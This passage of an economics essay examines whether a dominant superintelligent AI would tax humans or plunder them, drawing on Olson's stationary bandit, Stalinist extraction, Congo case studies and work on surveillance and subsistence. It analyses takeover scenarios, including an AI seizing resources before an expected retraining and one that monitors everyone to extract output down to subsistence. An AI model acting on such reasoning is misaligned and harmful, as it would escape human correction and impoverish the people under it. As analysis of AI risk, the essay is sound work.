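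In Pinter's model, human labour and AI work each make the other more productive, so an agent that diverts capacity gives up some of the resulting profit. This restrains his agents, though they are far from dominant. Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the risk of a disaster that destroys part of the economy's output. That risk makes useful work less rewarding and weakens the restraint, so the same economy may settle with little diversion or with a lot. Thompson's model has no account of production that could show when T would fall below s.

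Thompson also assumes that humans gain from trading with a superintelligence. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) reaches a different result in a model with many humans and AIs. If the strongest agents are far more powerful than the rest, there is no equilibrium in which the weaker agents adopt what the strongest offer, so the weaker agents do not benefit from them. This matters little for an AI that taxes, but it is a problem for the credit case, where the AI has to offer people something they want.

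Thompson's paper seems to have drawn little published comment. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, welcomed it as an economist's contribution to a subject that, in the blog's view, lacks serious models, but added that no single paper is the final word.

### The argument as five premises

Without the zinc, and applied to a dominant AI, the case for human survival runs as follows:

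1. The AI wants things that humans produce.
2. It expects to rule for a long time and cares enough about later gains to wait for them.
3. Taking less than everything yields it more in the long run, because people who keep something produce more.
4. Humans yield more than it costs the AI to keep them alive, working and supervised.
5. The AI can do nothing better with the land, energy and materials that humans use.

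If all five are true, the AI does better by taxing humans than by plundering or replacing them.

Thompson states the first three premises openly, as the demand for zinc, the size of δ, and the assumption that T is larger than s. He leaves premises 4 and 5 implicit by treating T as pure gain. If the AI collects 40 a year from people but spends 45 keeping them alive and at work, it loses 5 a year, and a longer reign increases the total loss.

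Premise 5 can fail even if humans cost almost nothing to keep. Suppose the AI could seize everything, clear people off the land and earn 60 a year there with its own machines. The 60 then replaces s in the inequality. Because 60 is more than the 40 from tax, the AI gains more by removing people at any discount factor. Removing them is worth 80 more to it than taxing them when δ is one half, and 240 more when δ is nine tenths. Greater patience, which protected people in Thompson's monopoly case, would therefore give the AI a stronger reason to remove them.

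## The ruler's aims, security and patience

The first two premises, about what the AI wants and how far ahead it looks, describe the ruler rather than its subjects. Olson assumes that his stationary bandit wants revenue, holds his territory securely and looks far ahead. Many real rulers have lacked at least one of these qualities, and their subjects have usually suffered as a result.

### Rulers who want something besides revenue

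In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?*, the economist Tyler Cowen writes that Olson's approach has never fully convinced him, because much of it treats the stationary bandit as a kind of profit-maximiser. Cowen thinks Stalin and Mao may have been maximising their personal power instead, or "something even more idiosyncratic". Both men ruled until they died, and millions of people died under their policies, so an intention to move on can't explain the harm.

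In his article, Olson notes that a ruler can consume far more than he could ever eat or wear. He thinks autocrats' appetite for military power, prestige and larger domains costs their societies more than luxuries such as the palace of Versailles or Imelda Marcos's three thousand pairs of shoes. Armies need steel, grain and conscripts, so a ruler who wants military power also wants as much output as he can get. Olson adds that satisfying the Soviet Union's dictators took a large proportion of everything the country produced.

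This answer works better if power means tanks than if it means that nobody is left who could oppose the ruler. A ruler can gain the second kind of power by killing capable people, but he loses revenue when he does. Suppose a province pays him 10 units a year under a popular governor and would pay 7 without the governor and his best officials. A ruler who wants only revenue leaves them alone, but one who would give up more than 3 units a year to be rid of a possible rival has them killed. Olson could account for the killings by adding the ruler's peace of mind to his payoffs. But the theory would then no longer predict that a settled ruler protects his subjects, because the ruler's behavior would depend on what else he wanted and how much.

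### What an AI would want from people

Cowen's objection seems weaker against an AI in one respect. Stalin presumably enjoyed power for its own sake, while the AI in Thompson's model wants zinc only to make paperclips. Since resources help with almost any goal, an AI is likely to care about revenue even if its final goal is strange. It would not give up income to satisfy its vanity unless its training happened to make it vain.

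An AI could want resources without wanting what people produce, though. Olson's argument applies to goods that people renew every year and would stop renewing if a ruler took them all. Grain fits this description well, but zinc fits it less well, because the ore stays in the ground whether or not anyone is alive. People mine and refine the ore, but their work matters to the AI only as long as it has better uses for its own machines.

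Thompson says his argument about punishment also covers an AI that wants computer chips, raw materials, human labour or political power. That seems right, since a large enough fine can deter any theft. But an encompassing interest would not restrain the AI in all of these cases. People don't produce new political power each year, so an AI that seized all of it would lose no future output.

An AI whose only goal was modest, such as keeping one factory clean, might have little reason to tax or plunder the world's economy. But it could still seek a lot of resources if it aimed to be nearly certain of success, because reserves, spare parts and defences against interference each make failure a little less likely.

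Some other goals require people but not their output. An AI that wanted human approval would have a lasting reason to keep humans alive, but they would not need to be productive, and drugging them might be an easier way to get their approval than making them prosperous. The incentive that restrains a stationary bandit would not protect people here, because the AI would lose nothing it wanted if they became poorer or less free.

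Olson's argument probably best fits an AI that wants something only humans can make, such as new novels by human authors. It would lose its supply if they died or gave up writing. This would be a good reason for restraint, but it requires the AI to have a rather particular goal.

### Rulers who fear their subjects

Cowen also objects that a stationary bandit has a whole country to lose, so he may hold on to it more fiercely than a roving bandit would. He may also resist liberalisation for fear that a richer and freer society would overthrow him.

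A ruler could collect more over his whole reign by keeping his people poor if that made him harder to overthrow. For example, he might collect 50 units a year if he lets them prosper, but face a 10% risk of overthrow each year. If he keeps them poor and isolated, he might collect only 30 units a year but face a 2% risk. He can expect to rule for ten years and collect 500 units in the first case, and to rule for fifty years and collect 1,500 in the second.

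In this example, patience makes the ruler worse for his subjects. A ruler who cared only about the present year would take the 50 and let them prosper, but one with a discount factor above about 0.91 would prefer to keep them poor.

Olson doubts that mass revolt is the main danger to autocrats. They can survive while imposing terrible suffering, because no single subject gains enough from a revolt to justify the risk of joining it. When autocrats fall, it is often in a struggle over succession, and another autocrat often takes over. But Olson also argues that democracy tends to emerge where force and resources are so widely dispersed that no leader can overpower the others, as in England after its civil wars. An autocrat who agreed with him would have good reason to stop other people from becoming rich, which is roughly what Cowen expects.

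Curtis Yarvin, an American writer who wants companies to own and run states, also blames the violence of dictators on insecurity. *Against political freedom* (Unqualified Reservations, 2007) compares totalitarian regimes to criminal gangs, where somebody always wants the boss's job. Everyone with power therefore takes what he can while he can, and nobody considers the loss to the country. Yarvin notes that such regimes often murdered their most economically productive citizens, which Olson's ruler would not do.

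Yarvin contrasts them with a company that owns a country securely. It would keep its promises to residents, because breaking one would lower its share price, and it would let them write whatever they liked, because nothing they wrote could threaten it. He may be right that a secure ruler would tolerate free writing, but security did not make past rulers moderate in other ways. The Bourbons and Habsburgs, whose reigns he prefers to the democratic era, are also Olson's examples of kings who collected all the tax they could. Yarvin's company gives residents a better deal partly because he assumes a contract that fixes the tax rate and shareholders who lose money if the company breaks its promises, neither of which a dominant AI would have.

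A fully dominant AI would at least have no motive to keep people weak. They would be no more dangerous to it rich than poor, so holding them back would reduce its revenue without making it safer.

That condition may be hard to meet in practice. The people who yield the most tax are likely to be those with power stations, chip factories and engineers, who could also build another AI. An AI that nobody could defeat today might still worry about what they would build in twenty years. It could ban some kinds of work and monitor the rest, much as a king might let peasants farm but not make weapons, but this would reduce its revenue somewhat.

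The more an AI has to lose, including holdings elsewhere, the less risk it would accept from humans. If it collects 40 units a year from them and would lose a million units to a human-built rival, a yearly chance of one in 25,000 that such a rival appears cancels the whole benefit of taxing them. So the AI escapes the dictator's problem only if it is almost completely secure or can disarm people using few resources.

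The AI's own subordinates might also threaten it. The economist Joshua Gans argued in 2018 that a paperclip-making AI might hold back from seizing everything because it would have to delegate the work to other AIs and could not be sure of controlling them. Thompson mentions this argument but assumes an AI strong enough to control any sub-agents.

### How long a ruler expects to stay

Olson himself argues that settled rulers who plunder do so because they don't expect to last. An autocrat who cares only about getting through the next year gains by seizing any asset whose tax yield over that year is less than its value. He also gains by refusing to pay his debts and by printing money. Olson says that an autocrat with no reason to consider the future has the same incentives as a roving bandit and becomes one.

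This rule applies to each asset separately, so a ruler with a shorter horizon takes more kinds of property. For example, a mill might be worth 100 units and yield 10 a year in tax, while an ox might be worth 20 and yield 5. A ruler who expects to stay for six years would collect 60 from the mill and 30 from the ox, before interest, so he seizes the mill and spares the ox. If he expects to stay for only three years, he seizes both. People who expect this will not build mills.

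Olson thinks subjects therefore had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king". A king who cares about his heirs looks further ahead, which might help explain why dynasties were so common, even though a king's son is rarely the most talented person for the job. But an absolute ruler cannot have an independent body that would install his successor, because that body could also remove him, so the succession tends to remain uncertain. According to Olson, there has never been a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who continuously respected their subjects' property.

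This explanation is hard to test because anyone can attribute a short horizon to a ruler after he has plundered. A fair test needs a ruler who lost his prospects for reasons unrelated to the people he taxed.

### Rebels who could no longer tax

The Congolese army's operation against the FDLR rebels in 2009 comes close to such a test. According to Henn and colleagues, the government launched it as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in a different province, so events in the villages did not cause it. About 22,000 Congolese soldiers and 8,000 UN troops faced at most 4,000 rebels. By December the rebels had withdrawn without a fight from the targeted villages in Basile, the chiefdom at the centre of the study.

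Until then the rebels had governed much as Olson would expect. They collected a poll tax in 94% of their villages and road tolls in 83%, ran courts, and took about $65 a year from the average household. Armed groups attacked these villages half as often as other villages. The same factions were also pillaging villages they did not control, so their restraint in their own villages doesn't seem to have come from good character.

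The researchers interviewed 1,537 households in 239 villages and reconstructed the attacks on each village since 1995. Their main estimate uses 193 of the villages and leaves out a district where a separate army reorganisation had let in other rebels. They took the villages that the FDLR controlled in 2008 and measured how much more often it attacked them after the operation than before. They then subtracted the change in the other villages over the same years, which removes the effect of anything that made the whole region more or less violent.

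| Event in a village in a given year | Rate before | Increase due to the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Any attack by the FDLR | 7% | 24 points |
| FDLR attack to pillage | 4% | 22 points |
| FDLR attack to punish | 2% | 4 points |
| FDLR attack to conquer | 2% | none |
| Kidnapping | 6% | 23 points |
| Plunder | 7% | 20 points |
| Rape | 4% | 12 points |
| Killing | 6% | 3 points, possibly by chance |

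The figures for plunder and rape given earlier come from the study's introduction, which does not match its detailed results. The motives add up to more than 24 points because one attack can have several. Attacks by other armed groups did not change. Only 18 of the original villages were in Basile, but when the researchers returned in 2022 and added 21 more, they found the same pattern.

The researchers also calculated that the rebels had to hold a village for 3.7 months before taxing it paid better than robbing it. An average pillage brought in goods worth $5,465, while taxing a village brought in about $1,490 a month. Leaving interest aside, a raid paid better only if the rebels expected at least a one-in-four chance of losing the village each month. The calculation assumes that a pillaged village pays no tax afterwards. If it went on paying half, the break-even time would double to a little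 over seven months, so even then a bandit doesn't seem to need much patience to prefer taxing.

Plunder also brought in less than taxation. After the operation, the rebels plundered about $4 a year from the average household, compared with the $65 they had collected in tax, but did far more harm.

Lost income alone does not seem to explain the raids. If it did, the rebels should have raided any village within reach, but the researchers found that attacks rose only where the FDLR now rarely collected anything. By contrast, within three years of an earlier peace agreement that brought other rebel groups into the army, rebel control of the affected villages fell from 90% to under 10%, and the share of villages suffering violence fell from 30% to under 10%. These rebels gave up their territory without plundering it, though the deal seems to have encouraged other men to form armed groups and demand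 the same terms.

The study is good evidence that the same men will tax or plunder depending on which is more profitable. It is less direct evidence about time horizons, because the operation ended the rebels' ability to tax rather than shortening how long they expected to keep it. A more direct test would look at a ruler who still held his villages but knew he would lose them next year.

### Whether a digital mind is patient

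Thompson expects an AI to be patient because backups would let it live indefinitely, but a long life does not guarantee patience. Twenty-year-olds have more years ahead of them than seventy-year-olds, yet they are not known for saving more. How much an AI cares about next year depends on its goal. If it wants to make as many paperclips as possible over all time, its discount factor is close to 1. But if it wants to make as many as possible by the end of the month, materials it gets next year are useless to it, however long it will live.

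Speed could also make an AI less patient. Suppose an AI thinks a hundred times faster than a person and discounts later gains by only 1% for each year it experiences. It experiences a hundred years while humans bring in one harvest, so a unit of next year's harvest is worth 0.99^100, or about 0.37 units, to it today. In the earlier example, where plunder brought in 100 units at once and tax brought in 40 a year, the AI needed a discount factor of at least two-thirds to prefer taxing, so this AI would plunder. There is no particular reason to think an AI would discount by experienced time, but Thompson's argument from lifespan doesn't rule it out.

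Survival also matters less than continued control. The FDLR's fighters survived the army's operation but turned to plunder because they no longer held the villages. An AI could likewise survive for centuries as a stored backup without being able to collect tax.

Thompson's condition can include the risk of losing control. If p is the chance that the AI will still rule one period from now, a unit of tax due then is worth δp today, so δp replaces δ. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 and the payoffs above plunders if it sees more than about a one-in-three chance of losing control each year. In the earlier example where people also owned stored wealth, the required discount factor was 0.875, so a yearly risk of about 12% would be enough to make it plunder.

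Who takes over makes a large difference. If humans could retrain or replace the AI, it would not be dominant, and they could presumably punish it too. The danger would then come earlier, because an AI that expected retraining next month would have only a month to seize anything for its present goal.

Losing control to a successor with the same goal would hardly matter to the AI. The successor would collect the tax and spend it on the same things, so the AI would have no reason to plunder its subjects before handing over control. A king with a devoted heir is in a similar position, except that the king can't be sure the heir will resemble him.

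Humans fare worst when the AI has a rival with a different goal. Anything the AI leaves in human hands will then serve the rival's purposes and may even help the rival win, so the AI would do better to take what it can now, especially if it could use the proceeds to stay ahead. Thompson's assumption of patience is therefore plausible for an AI with an open-ended goal and no competitor in sight. It is much less plausible for an AI that has only just overtaken its competitors, which is probably when any AI would first become strong enough to plunder people.

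### Rubber in the Congo Free State

The Congo Free State is harder to reconcile with the theory, because its ruler plundered it even though he had no serious rival there. The theory implies that an owner with an encompassing interest in people's work should protect them. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the territory as his personal possession from 1885 to 1908, and by the mid-1890s his forces had defeated the Zanzibari traders who competed with him in the east. His officials and the companies he granted concessions to forced villagers to collect wild rubber by flogging them, taking their families hostage and killing people in villages that collected too little. Historians disagree about the number of deaths from violence, hunger and disease, but many estimates run into the millions.

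Part of the explanation may be that the rubber boom was not going to last. The rubber came from wild vines. Villagers could tap them carefully or cut them down to get more at once, and those with a quota to meet often cut them down. Suppose a vine yields 2 units a year if they tap it and 10 units in total if they cut it down. A ruler who can sell rubber for twenty years wants them to tap it. But planters in Asia were growing rubber trees that would take several years to mature, and the price of wild rubber was likely to fall when they did. If the price collapsed after four years, a tapped vine would yield only 8 units before then, and even a perfectly patient ruler would prefer the 10 units from cutting it down. The same reasoning applied to the people who collected the rubber, since their work would be worth much less to the ruler after the boom.

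Some concessions were long. Abir, one of the largest companies, received its territory in 1892 for thirty years. But the agents who ran its posts usually stayed for only a few years and earned more if they sent out more rubber, so dead vines and deserted villages were a problem for their successors. By 1906 the rubber was running out and the state had taken over Abir's territory.

Leopold's position was also less secure than it looked. In 1890 the Belgian government had lent him money in return for the option of annexing the Congo ten years later, and Belgium annexed it in 1908 after an international campaign against his rule. We can't tell from one case which of these causes mattered most, and each allows Olson's defenders to say that Leopold was not a stationary bandit. But if they are right, a monopoly over a territory is not enough to make a ruler a stationary bandit. The people who collect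 for him must also share his long view, and what they collect must keep its value.

A dominant AI might manage its agents better than Leopold did, particularly if they were copies of itself. But patience would not help its subjects if their output were about to lose its value. In the example with stored wealth, the AI can seize 200 units at once or collect 25 a year. Even if it doesn't discount the future, taxing people yields more than seizing their wealth only if the tax lasts more than eight years. If it expects their output to be worth taxing for another twenty years, it can tax them for twelve and then take everything.

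## Extraction down to subsistence

A ruler who is patient, secure and sure of his subjects' future output will tax them instead of plundering them, but those conditions don't determine how much he leaves them. The formula 1/(1 + ε) assumes that he takes a percentage of what they make. If he knows enough about them, he can collect far more in another way without reducing output.

Real rulers rarely know enough to take everything above subsistence. People can hide part of what they produce, work more slowly, or move away. Farmers who can easily bury a fifth of the crop will keep at least that fifth. A tenant who could earn 30 sacks of grain across the border, and would lose 5 by moving, will leave unless his ruler lets him keep about 25. Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011), in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, add that fear of rebellion and the cost of policing also stop elites from taking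 everything.

Hiding income still matters a lot in rich countries. Kenworthy writes in *The Good Society* that people cheat very little on tax when an employer or a bank reports their income. Among people who mostly report their own income, the evasion rate is about 50% in Denmark and 56% in the United States.

### Taxing what people could produce

Suppose a farmer grows 100 sacks a year untaxed and needs 20 to subsist. If his elasticity is 1, a 50% tax cuts his crop to 50 sacks, and the ruler gets 25. Now suppose the ruler instead demands 80 sacks a year, however much the farmer grows.

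| | No tax | 50% tax | Levy of 80 sacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Ruler takes | 0 | 25 | 80 |
| Farmer keeps | 100 | 25 | 20 |
| Farmer's share of one more sack | all | half | all |

Under the levy, a farmer who works less and grows 90 sacks still owes 80 and has only 10 to eat. If he grows 101, he keeps the extra sack. He therefore grows twice as much as he would under the tax but ends up with less. Economists call this kind of levy a lump-sum tax and often treat it as ideally efficient, because it doesn't discourage anyone from working. Here the ruler gets the whole benefit of that efficiency.

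The ruler could go further. If the farmer could grow 120 sacks by working every hour of daylight, a ruler who knew this could demand 100. The levy is limited by what the farmer can produce, which may be well above what he would choose to produce untaxed.

This only works if refusing to pay is worse for the farmer than a year's labour for bare subsistence, so the ruler needs a threat he can carry out. He must also keep to the levy he announced. If he sees that the farmer grew 101 sacks and raises next year's levy to 81, the farmer learns not to grow the extra sack.

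The hardest requirement is knowing how much each person can produce. Suppose one neighbour can grow only 90 sacks and another can grow 140. A levy of 80 leaves the weaker farmer with 10 sacks, on which he starves, and the stronger one with a comfortable 60. To leave both with exactly 20, the ruler has to take 70 from the weaker farmer and 120 from the stronger. He can't just base the levies on last year's crops, because the stronger farmer would then have a reason to grow less.

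### Olson on Stalin's wages

In his posthumous last book, *Power and Prosperity* (2000), Olson thought that Stalin had found a practical way to do something like this. The Soviet state took over industry, so the income from capital went to the government. Workers earned piece rates (a payment for each item they made) and paid high prices for food and other necessities. The state thus took most of the value of a worker's basic output and taxed any output beyond that much more lightly. Woodruff (2001), in a mostly hostile review, considers this account of Stalinism one of the best parts of the book.

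The scheme also took more from abler people. *New Light on Socialism* (The Mises Review, 2000) quotes Olson explaining that the state set base wages for skilled jobs at almost the same level as for unskilled ones. Skilled people took those jobs anyway, because they could keep most of what their extra work produced.

Suppose a labourer produces 100 units in normal hours and an engineer produces 300. The state leaves each a base wage of 25, taking 75 from the labourer and 275 from the engineer. If both can work a tenth longer and keep what they produce in that time, the labourer gains 10 and the engineer 30, so the engineer still prefers to be an engineer. Her choice of job reveals her ability, so the state doesn't have to measure it.

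Farming followed a similar pattern. Higgs's review of *Power and Prosperity* notes that collective farms owed the state fixed quotas and that farmers could put their remaining effort into small private plots. Econlib's *Biography of Mancur Olson is now online* gives two reasons why such a system makes people work more. They are poorer, so they can afford less leisure, and they keep most of what an extra hour earns them.

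Olson believed that no government could do this where the same laws applied to everyone. Woodruff finds that naive, because a tax on necessities falls hardest on the poor even under laws that apply to everyone, and the American social security tax stopped at an income of $80,000. He seems to be right that tax rates can fall as income rises in a country with the rule of law, but it would be harder for such a country to take nearly all of the engineer's first 300 units.

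### What Stalin could not see

Gregory and Harrison (2004), in *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism*, use Soviet archives to work out how Stalin set consumption. In their model, he wants the largest possible gap between output and wages. Workers make no effort below some minimum wage and their greatest effort at a wage they consider fair. The wage that maximizes the gap lies between the two.

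Underpaying workers is a worse mistake for a dictator than overpaying them. Overpaying at least raises output, which recovers part of the cost, while underpaying by the same amount loses more output and risks strikes. Gregory and Harrison think this explains why a government that moved nearly 30% of national product out of private consumption between 1928 and 1937 worried so much about supplying the shops. Stalin read falling productivity as a sign that workers had too few supplies, and he personally ordered consumer goods sent to the cities where it was falling.

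Stalin also tried to make people work for less by punishing them. A law of June 1940 made it a crime for a state employee to be absent without permission for 20 minutes. The state employed 31 million people that year, and between 1940 and 1952 courts issued 15 million convictions for absenteeism or leaving a job.

Gregory and Harrison conclude that this level of coercion defeated its own purpose, largely because officials couldn't tell who was working hard. Eight ministries recorded almost a third of a million cases of "labor desertion" in 1947 but fewer than 55,000 convictions. Workers could also become criminals because their commuter bus broke down. If slackers usually escape punishment and hard workers may go to prison anyway, the threat of prison gives people little reason to work harder. Managers and workers also covered for one another, which took effort that could have gone into production.

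Olson considered this kind of concealment central to the Soviet decline. In *The Devolution of Centrally Planned Economies*, Murrell and Olson argue that a dictator's stake in output can produce rapid growth at first, but that his subordinates gradually learn to collude, especially by keeping information from the centre. Woodruff replies that Soviet ministries and factories were already lobbying and trading outside the plan in the 1930s. That is a good objection to Olson's explanation of the decline, but it suggests that people hid things from the ruler all along, which would still be a problem for a ruler who wants to tax them down to subsistence.

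### The famine of 1932–33

Soviet peasants fell below subsistence in 1932 and 1933, in a famine that killed millions of people, even though a self-interested ruler would seem to have no reason to push the people he lives on that far. Stalin had begun to force the peasants onto collective farms a few years earlier. Gregory and Harrison describe a government that could control how much land the farms sowed and what share of the crop it took, but not the size of the harvest. Yields collapsed while the state's share rose. The livestock died first, and then the farmers starved. They could not feed themselves from their own harvest because even petty theft from collective stocks could be punished by death.

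A fixed levy makes this kind of disaster more likely. If bad weather cuts the farmer's crop from 100 sacks to 70, he can't pay his 80 even if he eats nothing. He bears the whole loss unless the ruler notices in time and lowers the levy, whereas a percentage tax would automatically shift part of it to the ruler.

Historians disagree about how far Stalin intended the deaths. Robert Conquest argued that he used the famine to kill class enemies, while R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, whom Gregory and Harrison follow, describe leaders who later tried to limit the effects of their own bungling. Neither account is reassuring, because Stalin either valued something above revenue or wanted revenue and still starved the people who produced it.

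The Soviet Union had another famine in 1946–47. The economist Michael Ellman finds that the country had enough food to keep everyone alive, but the state decided who would go without. The theory implies that a ruler will feed people through a bad year if their later output is worth more to him than the grain, but he may miscalculate or have another use for the grain. Subsistence is therefore better understood as what a well-informed ruler leaves to people he wants to keep alive.

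### Harvests a ruler can see

Much of the Soviet failure came from poor information, so it matters what happens when a ruler's information improves. *Geography, Transparency, and Institutions* (Mayshar, Moav and Neeman, 2017) models a farmer whose crop is good only if he works hard and growing conditions are good. The landowner, who may be the state, sees the crop but not the effort, so after a poor harvest she can't be sure whether the farmer was lazy or unlucky.

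She does get a signal about the growing conditions, such as the height of a river. The signal is correct with probability q, which ranges from 0.5 (uninformative) to 1 (perfectly accurate). She can pay a farmer a bonus for a good crop and dismiss one whose crop was poor when the signal indicated good conditions. Dismissal is also costly, because she has to find and train a replacement.

In the paper's numerical example, the average crop is 1 unit and a hard-working farmer needs 0.6 to live. Conditions are good four years in five, and replacing a farmer costs the owner two average crops. If the signal is poor, dismissal is too expensive because she would often dismiss farmers who had worked hard, so she relies on the bonus alone and the farmer keeps 0.10 above subsistence. If the signal is perfect, he keeps only 0.03 above subsistence. He would lose all future bonuses if she caught him slacking,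 so a much smaller bonus is enough to keep him working.

The paper's formulas show that, with these numbers, the owner starts dismissing farmers once the signal is right about 84% of the time. The farmer's income above subsistence then drops at once from 0.10 to about 0.035, and a perfect signal would lower it only a little further. The owner is no richer at the switching point, because the farmer's loss only covers the cost of dismissing farmers who had done nothing wrong, about 3% of farmers a year. People can therefore lose most of what concealment gave them even when the ruler can't see everything.

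Below the threshold, the owner never dismisses anyone, so the farmer holds his land almost as securely as if he owned it. Mayshar and colleagues offer this as an explanation of property rights that requires no goodwill from the state, which leaves farmers on their land because it can't tell which of them to remove.

Mayshar and colleagues illustrate the theory with the ancient Near East. In Egypt the Nile flooded the fields each summer, and conditions within each irrigation basin were much the same for everybody. Officials were recording the height of the flood by the third millennium BCE, and in the Middle Ages the government used it to predict its tax revenue. They conjecture that the pharaohs did the same. The land nominally belonged to the king, village heads could reassign fields, and the few private leases that survive ran for a single year.

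Farmers in northern Mesopotamia depended on rain, and both rainfall and terrain varied so much that an outsider could not easily tell whether a poor harvest came from laziness or bad luck. Many families there owned the land they worked, although they often lost it to richer neighbours through debt. In southern Mesopotamia, farmers relied on canals that local elites controlled. Those elites owned most of the land and could observe the farming, but a distant king needed their help to do so. The south remained a region of rival city-states for most of two thousand years, and the empires that united it soon collapsed.

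Three civilisations are too few to establish a theory, and historians have to fill gaps in the Egyptian evidence with practices from much later periods. Other writers explain Egypt's strong state by the deserts around the valley, which kept peasants from running away. Mayshar and colleagues answer that the deserts don't explain the difference between northern and southern Mesopotamia. Both explanations may well be true of Egypt. Peasants were in the weakest position when the state could watch them and they had nowhere to go.

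### Coltan and gold

Sanchez de la Sierra's work in eastern Congo gives a better test, because the prices of coltan and gold changed there for reasons unrelated to the villages. His 2020 study covers 239 villages and 411 mining sites, with a yearly history of each from 1995 to 2013 based on people's recollections. He puts the peak coltan price in 2000 at $590 a kilogram, slightly below his earlier figure, and dates the main rise in gold prices to after 2006.

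Armed groups fought over the coltan mines before settling at them. The share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points in gold areas. The increase was concentrated in mines near an airstrip, where traders could fly the mineral out. Porters carry coltan out in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, so a few armed men on the road can inspect every load and take a share.

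Gold is easy to hide. A miner may find only a few grams in a day, and some miners swallow it to get it past a checkpoint. Armed groups therefore sold permits to enter the mines. They also taxed the food market and set up tax offices in the miners' home villages, because people can't hide that they eat and live somewhere. When the gold price doubled, a combined measure of armed control and protection in those villages rose by about a third of a standard deviation.

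To measure how much households gained, Sanchez de la Sierra combined purchases of cattle, the number of weddings, and the number of people moving into a village. Living under a local or regional militia was associated with a rise of 0.24 standard deviations in this measure, and living under Congolese army units with a rise of 0.32. Because armed groups may have picked villages that were about to prosper, he also used a 2003 peace agreement that made some groups leave for political reasons. By that method, the gain from a militia was 0.71 standard deviations. The study doesn't measure what share of their gold or coltan the miners kept, so it provides less evidence about how much armed groups leave people.

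### How close rulers have come to the limit

Milanovic and colleagues offer a way to measure how much elites have left untaken. They calculate how unequal a society could become if everyone outside a tiny elite lived at subsistence. Suppose 100 people each need 10 units to subsist, and together they produce 1,050. If 99 of them get 10 each, the last person gets 60, and inequality is low because there was little to take. If output rises to 2,000 and the 99 still get 10 each, the last person gets 1,010. The Gini coefficient, which is 0% when all incomes are equal and close to 100% when one person has everything, rises from 4.7% to 49.5%.

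If average income is α times subsistence and the elite is very small, the highest possible Gini is

(α − 1)/α.

The maximum possible Gini is 50% when average income is twice subsistence and 80% when it is five times subsistence. The extraction ratio is the actual Gini divided by this maximum, so a society with an average income of twice subsistence and a Gini of 40% has an extraction ratio of 80%.

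Milanovic and colleagues applied the measure to 28 societies, from the Roman Empire in the first century to British India in 1947. Many were close to the maximum, according to Our World in Data's *How unequal were pre-industrial societies* (2025), while Holland and England moved away from it as they developed. Mughal India in 1750 was the most extractive of all, according to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. Even without modern surveillance, many of these elites seem to have left most of the population with little more than subsistence.

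Alfani, Bolla and Scheidel (2025) revise earlier accounts of the ancient empires in *A comparison of income inequality in the Roman and Chinese Han empires*. They find that Han China around AD 2 was more unequal and more extractive than Rome around AD 165. Big Think reports Gini coefficients of 48% for China and 46% for Rome. The richest 1% received 26% of all income in China and 19% in Rome, while the poorer half received about a quarter in each.

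The extraction ratio is a rough measure, especially for poor societies. If people in the example with a ratio of 80% needed a fifth more to live on than the researcher assumed, average income would be only 1.67 times subsistence, the maximum Gini would fall to 40%, and the ratio would rise to 100%. The ratio also counts the income of landlords and merchants as well as the ruler's. It is probably safe to conclude that leaving people a generous surplus was uncommon, but not that one society took exactly 10% more than another.

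### What an AI that could watch everyone would leave

A dominant AI would remove most of the obstacles that have limited human rulers. By definition, people couldn't leave. If it could also monitor every field, workshop and purchase, they couldn't hide what they made. They could still pretend to be less capable than they were, as the strong farmer did. But an AI with records on millions of people could compare each of them with others of similar age, health and training, or lower one person's levy for a year and see how their output changed. To mislead it, people would have to keep holding back together, while it watched for anyone who stopped.

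Thompson's patient monopolist could then charge each person a fixed levy and leave people roughly what they needed to keep working. Mayshar and colleagues say that a lack of transparency, or "privacy", may protect people's freedom and possibly their living standards, and losing it here would leave people much worse off. The AI would also avoid Stalin's mistake of punishing the wrong people, so it would need fewer punishments to get the same work.

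Even so, keeping people at subsistence is often not the most profitable choice. Suppose a person who costs 20 units to keep produces 100, which leaves 80 for the AI. If another 10 units of food, medicine and schooling raise her output to 130, the AI gets 100. A self-interested ruler would keep spending until an extra unit raised output by only one unit. This could make people considerably healthier and better educated than survival requires, although schooling takes years to raise output, so only a patient ruler would provide it.

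The managers of the Gulag, the Soviet system of labour camps, slowly learned something similar. They cut the rations of prisoners who missed their quotas, which left those prisoners too weak to work properly. Early release was one of the best incentives they found, but it meant losing their best workers. By the system's last years, the camps were increasingly paying ordinary wages, a change that the historian Oleg Khlevnyuk called the "conversion of slaves to serfs".

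Work that needs initiative gives a ruler another reason to leave workers more. Suppose that an engineer who thinks hard about a problem has an even chance of finding an improvement worth 300 units, and that the effort is as unpleasant to her as losing 20 units. When she finds nothing, the AI can't tell whether the problem was too hard or she never tried. If it punished failure, an engineer who always tried would still be punished half the time. A bonus of 40 units for success makes the effort worthwhile, and the AI can expect to gain 130 units after paying it.

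The engineer gets 40 units out of 300, and half the time she gets nothing. That is more than subsistence, and a society of such people would live better than Stalin's peasants did. But the bonus only has to compensate her for her effort, however valuable the improvement is. If the AI could also tell whether she failed because the problem was hard or because she was lazy, it could threaten her as the landowner threatens the farmer, and pay her less.

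## Whether humans would produce more than they cost to keep

The engineer gets her bonus only because her work is useful to the AI. Thompson argues in a footnote that people's work would be useful to an AI even if it did every job better than they did. It could refine zinc itself, but its computing power would be worth more on problems such as designing nanomachines or planning interstellar engineering. People have nothing so valuable to do with their time, so the AI would leave the zinc to them and have a tax base to protect.

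### What comparative advantage shows

This argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle the economist David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do it than other producers would. Even someone who is worse than everyone else at everything has a comparative advantage in something.

The economics writer Noah Smith uses the principle to argue that people might keep well-paid jobs however good AI becomes. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) gives an example in which one unit of computing power can produce $1,000 an hour by seeing a patient or $2,000 an hour by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 an hour by seeing the patient. Suppose the doctor could also produce $10 an hour by doing engineering. If the AI sees the patient and the doctor does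 the engineering, they produce $1,010 in an hour. If they swap, they produce $2,200, so the doctor should see the patient even though the AI is five times better at it.

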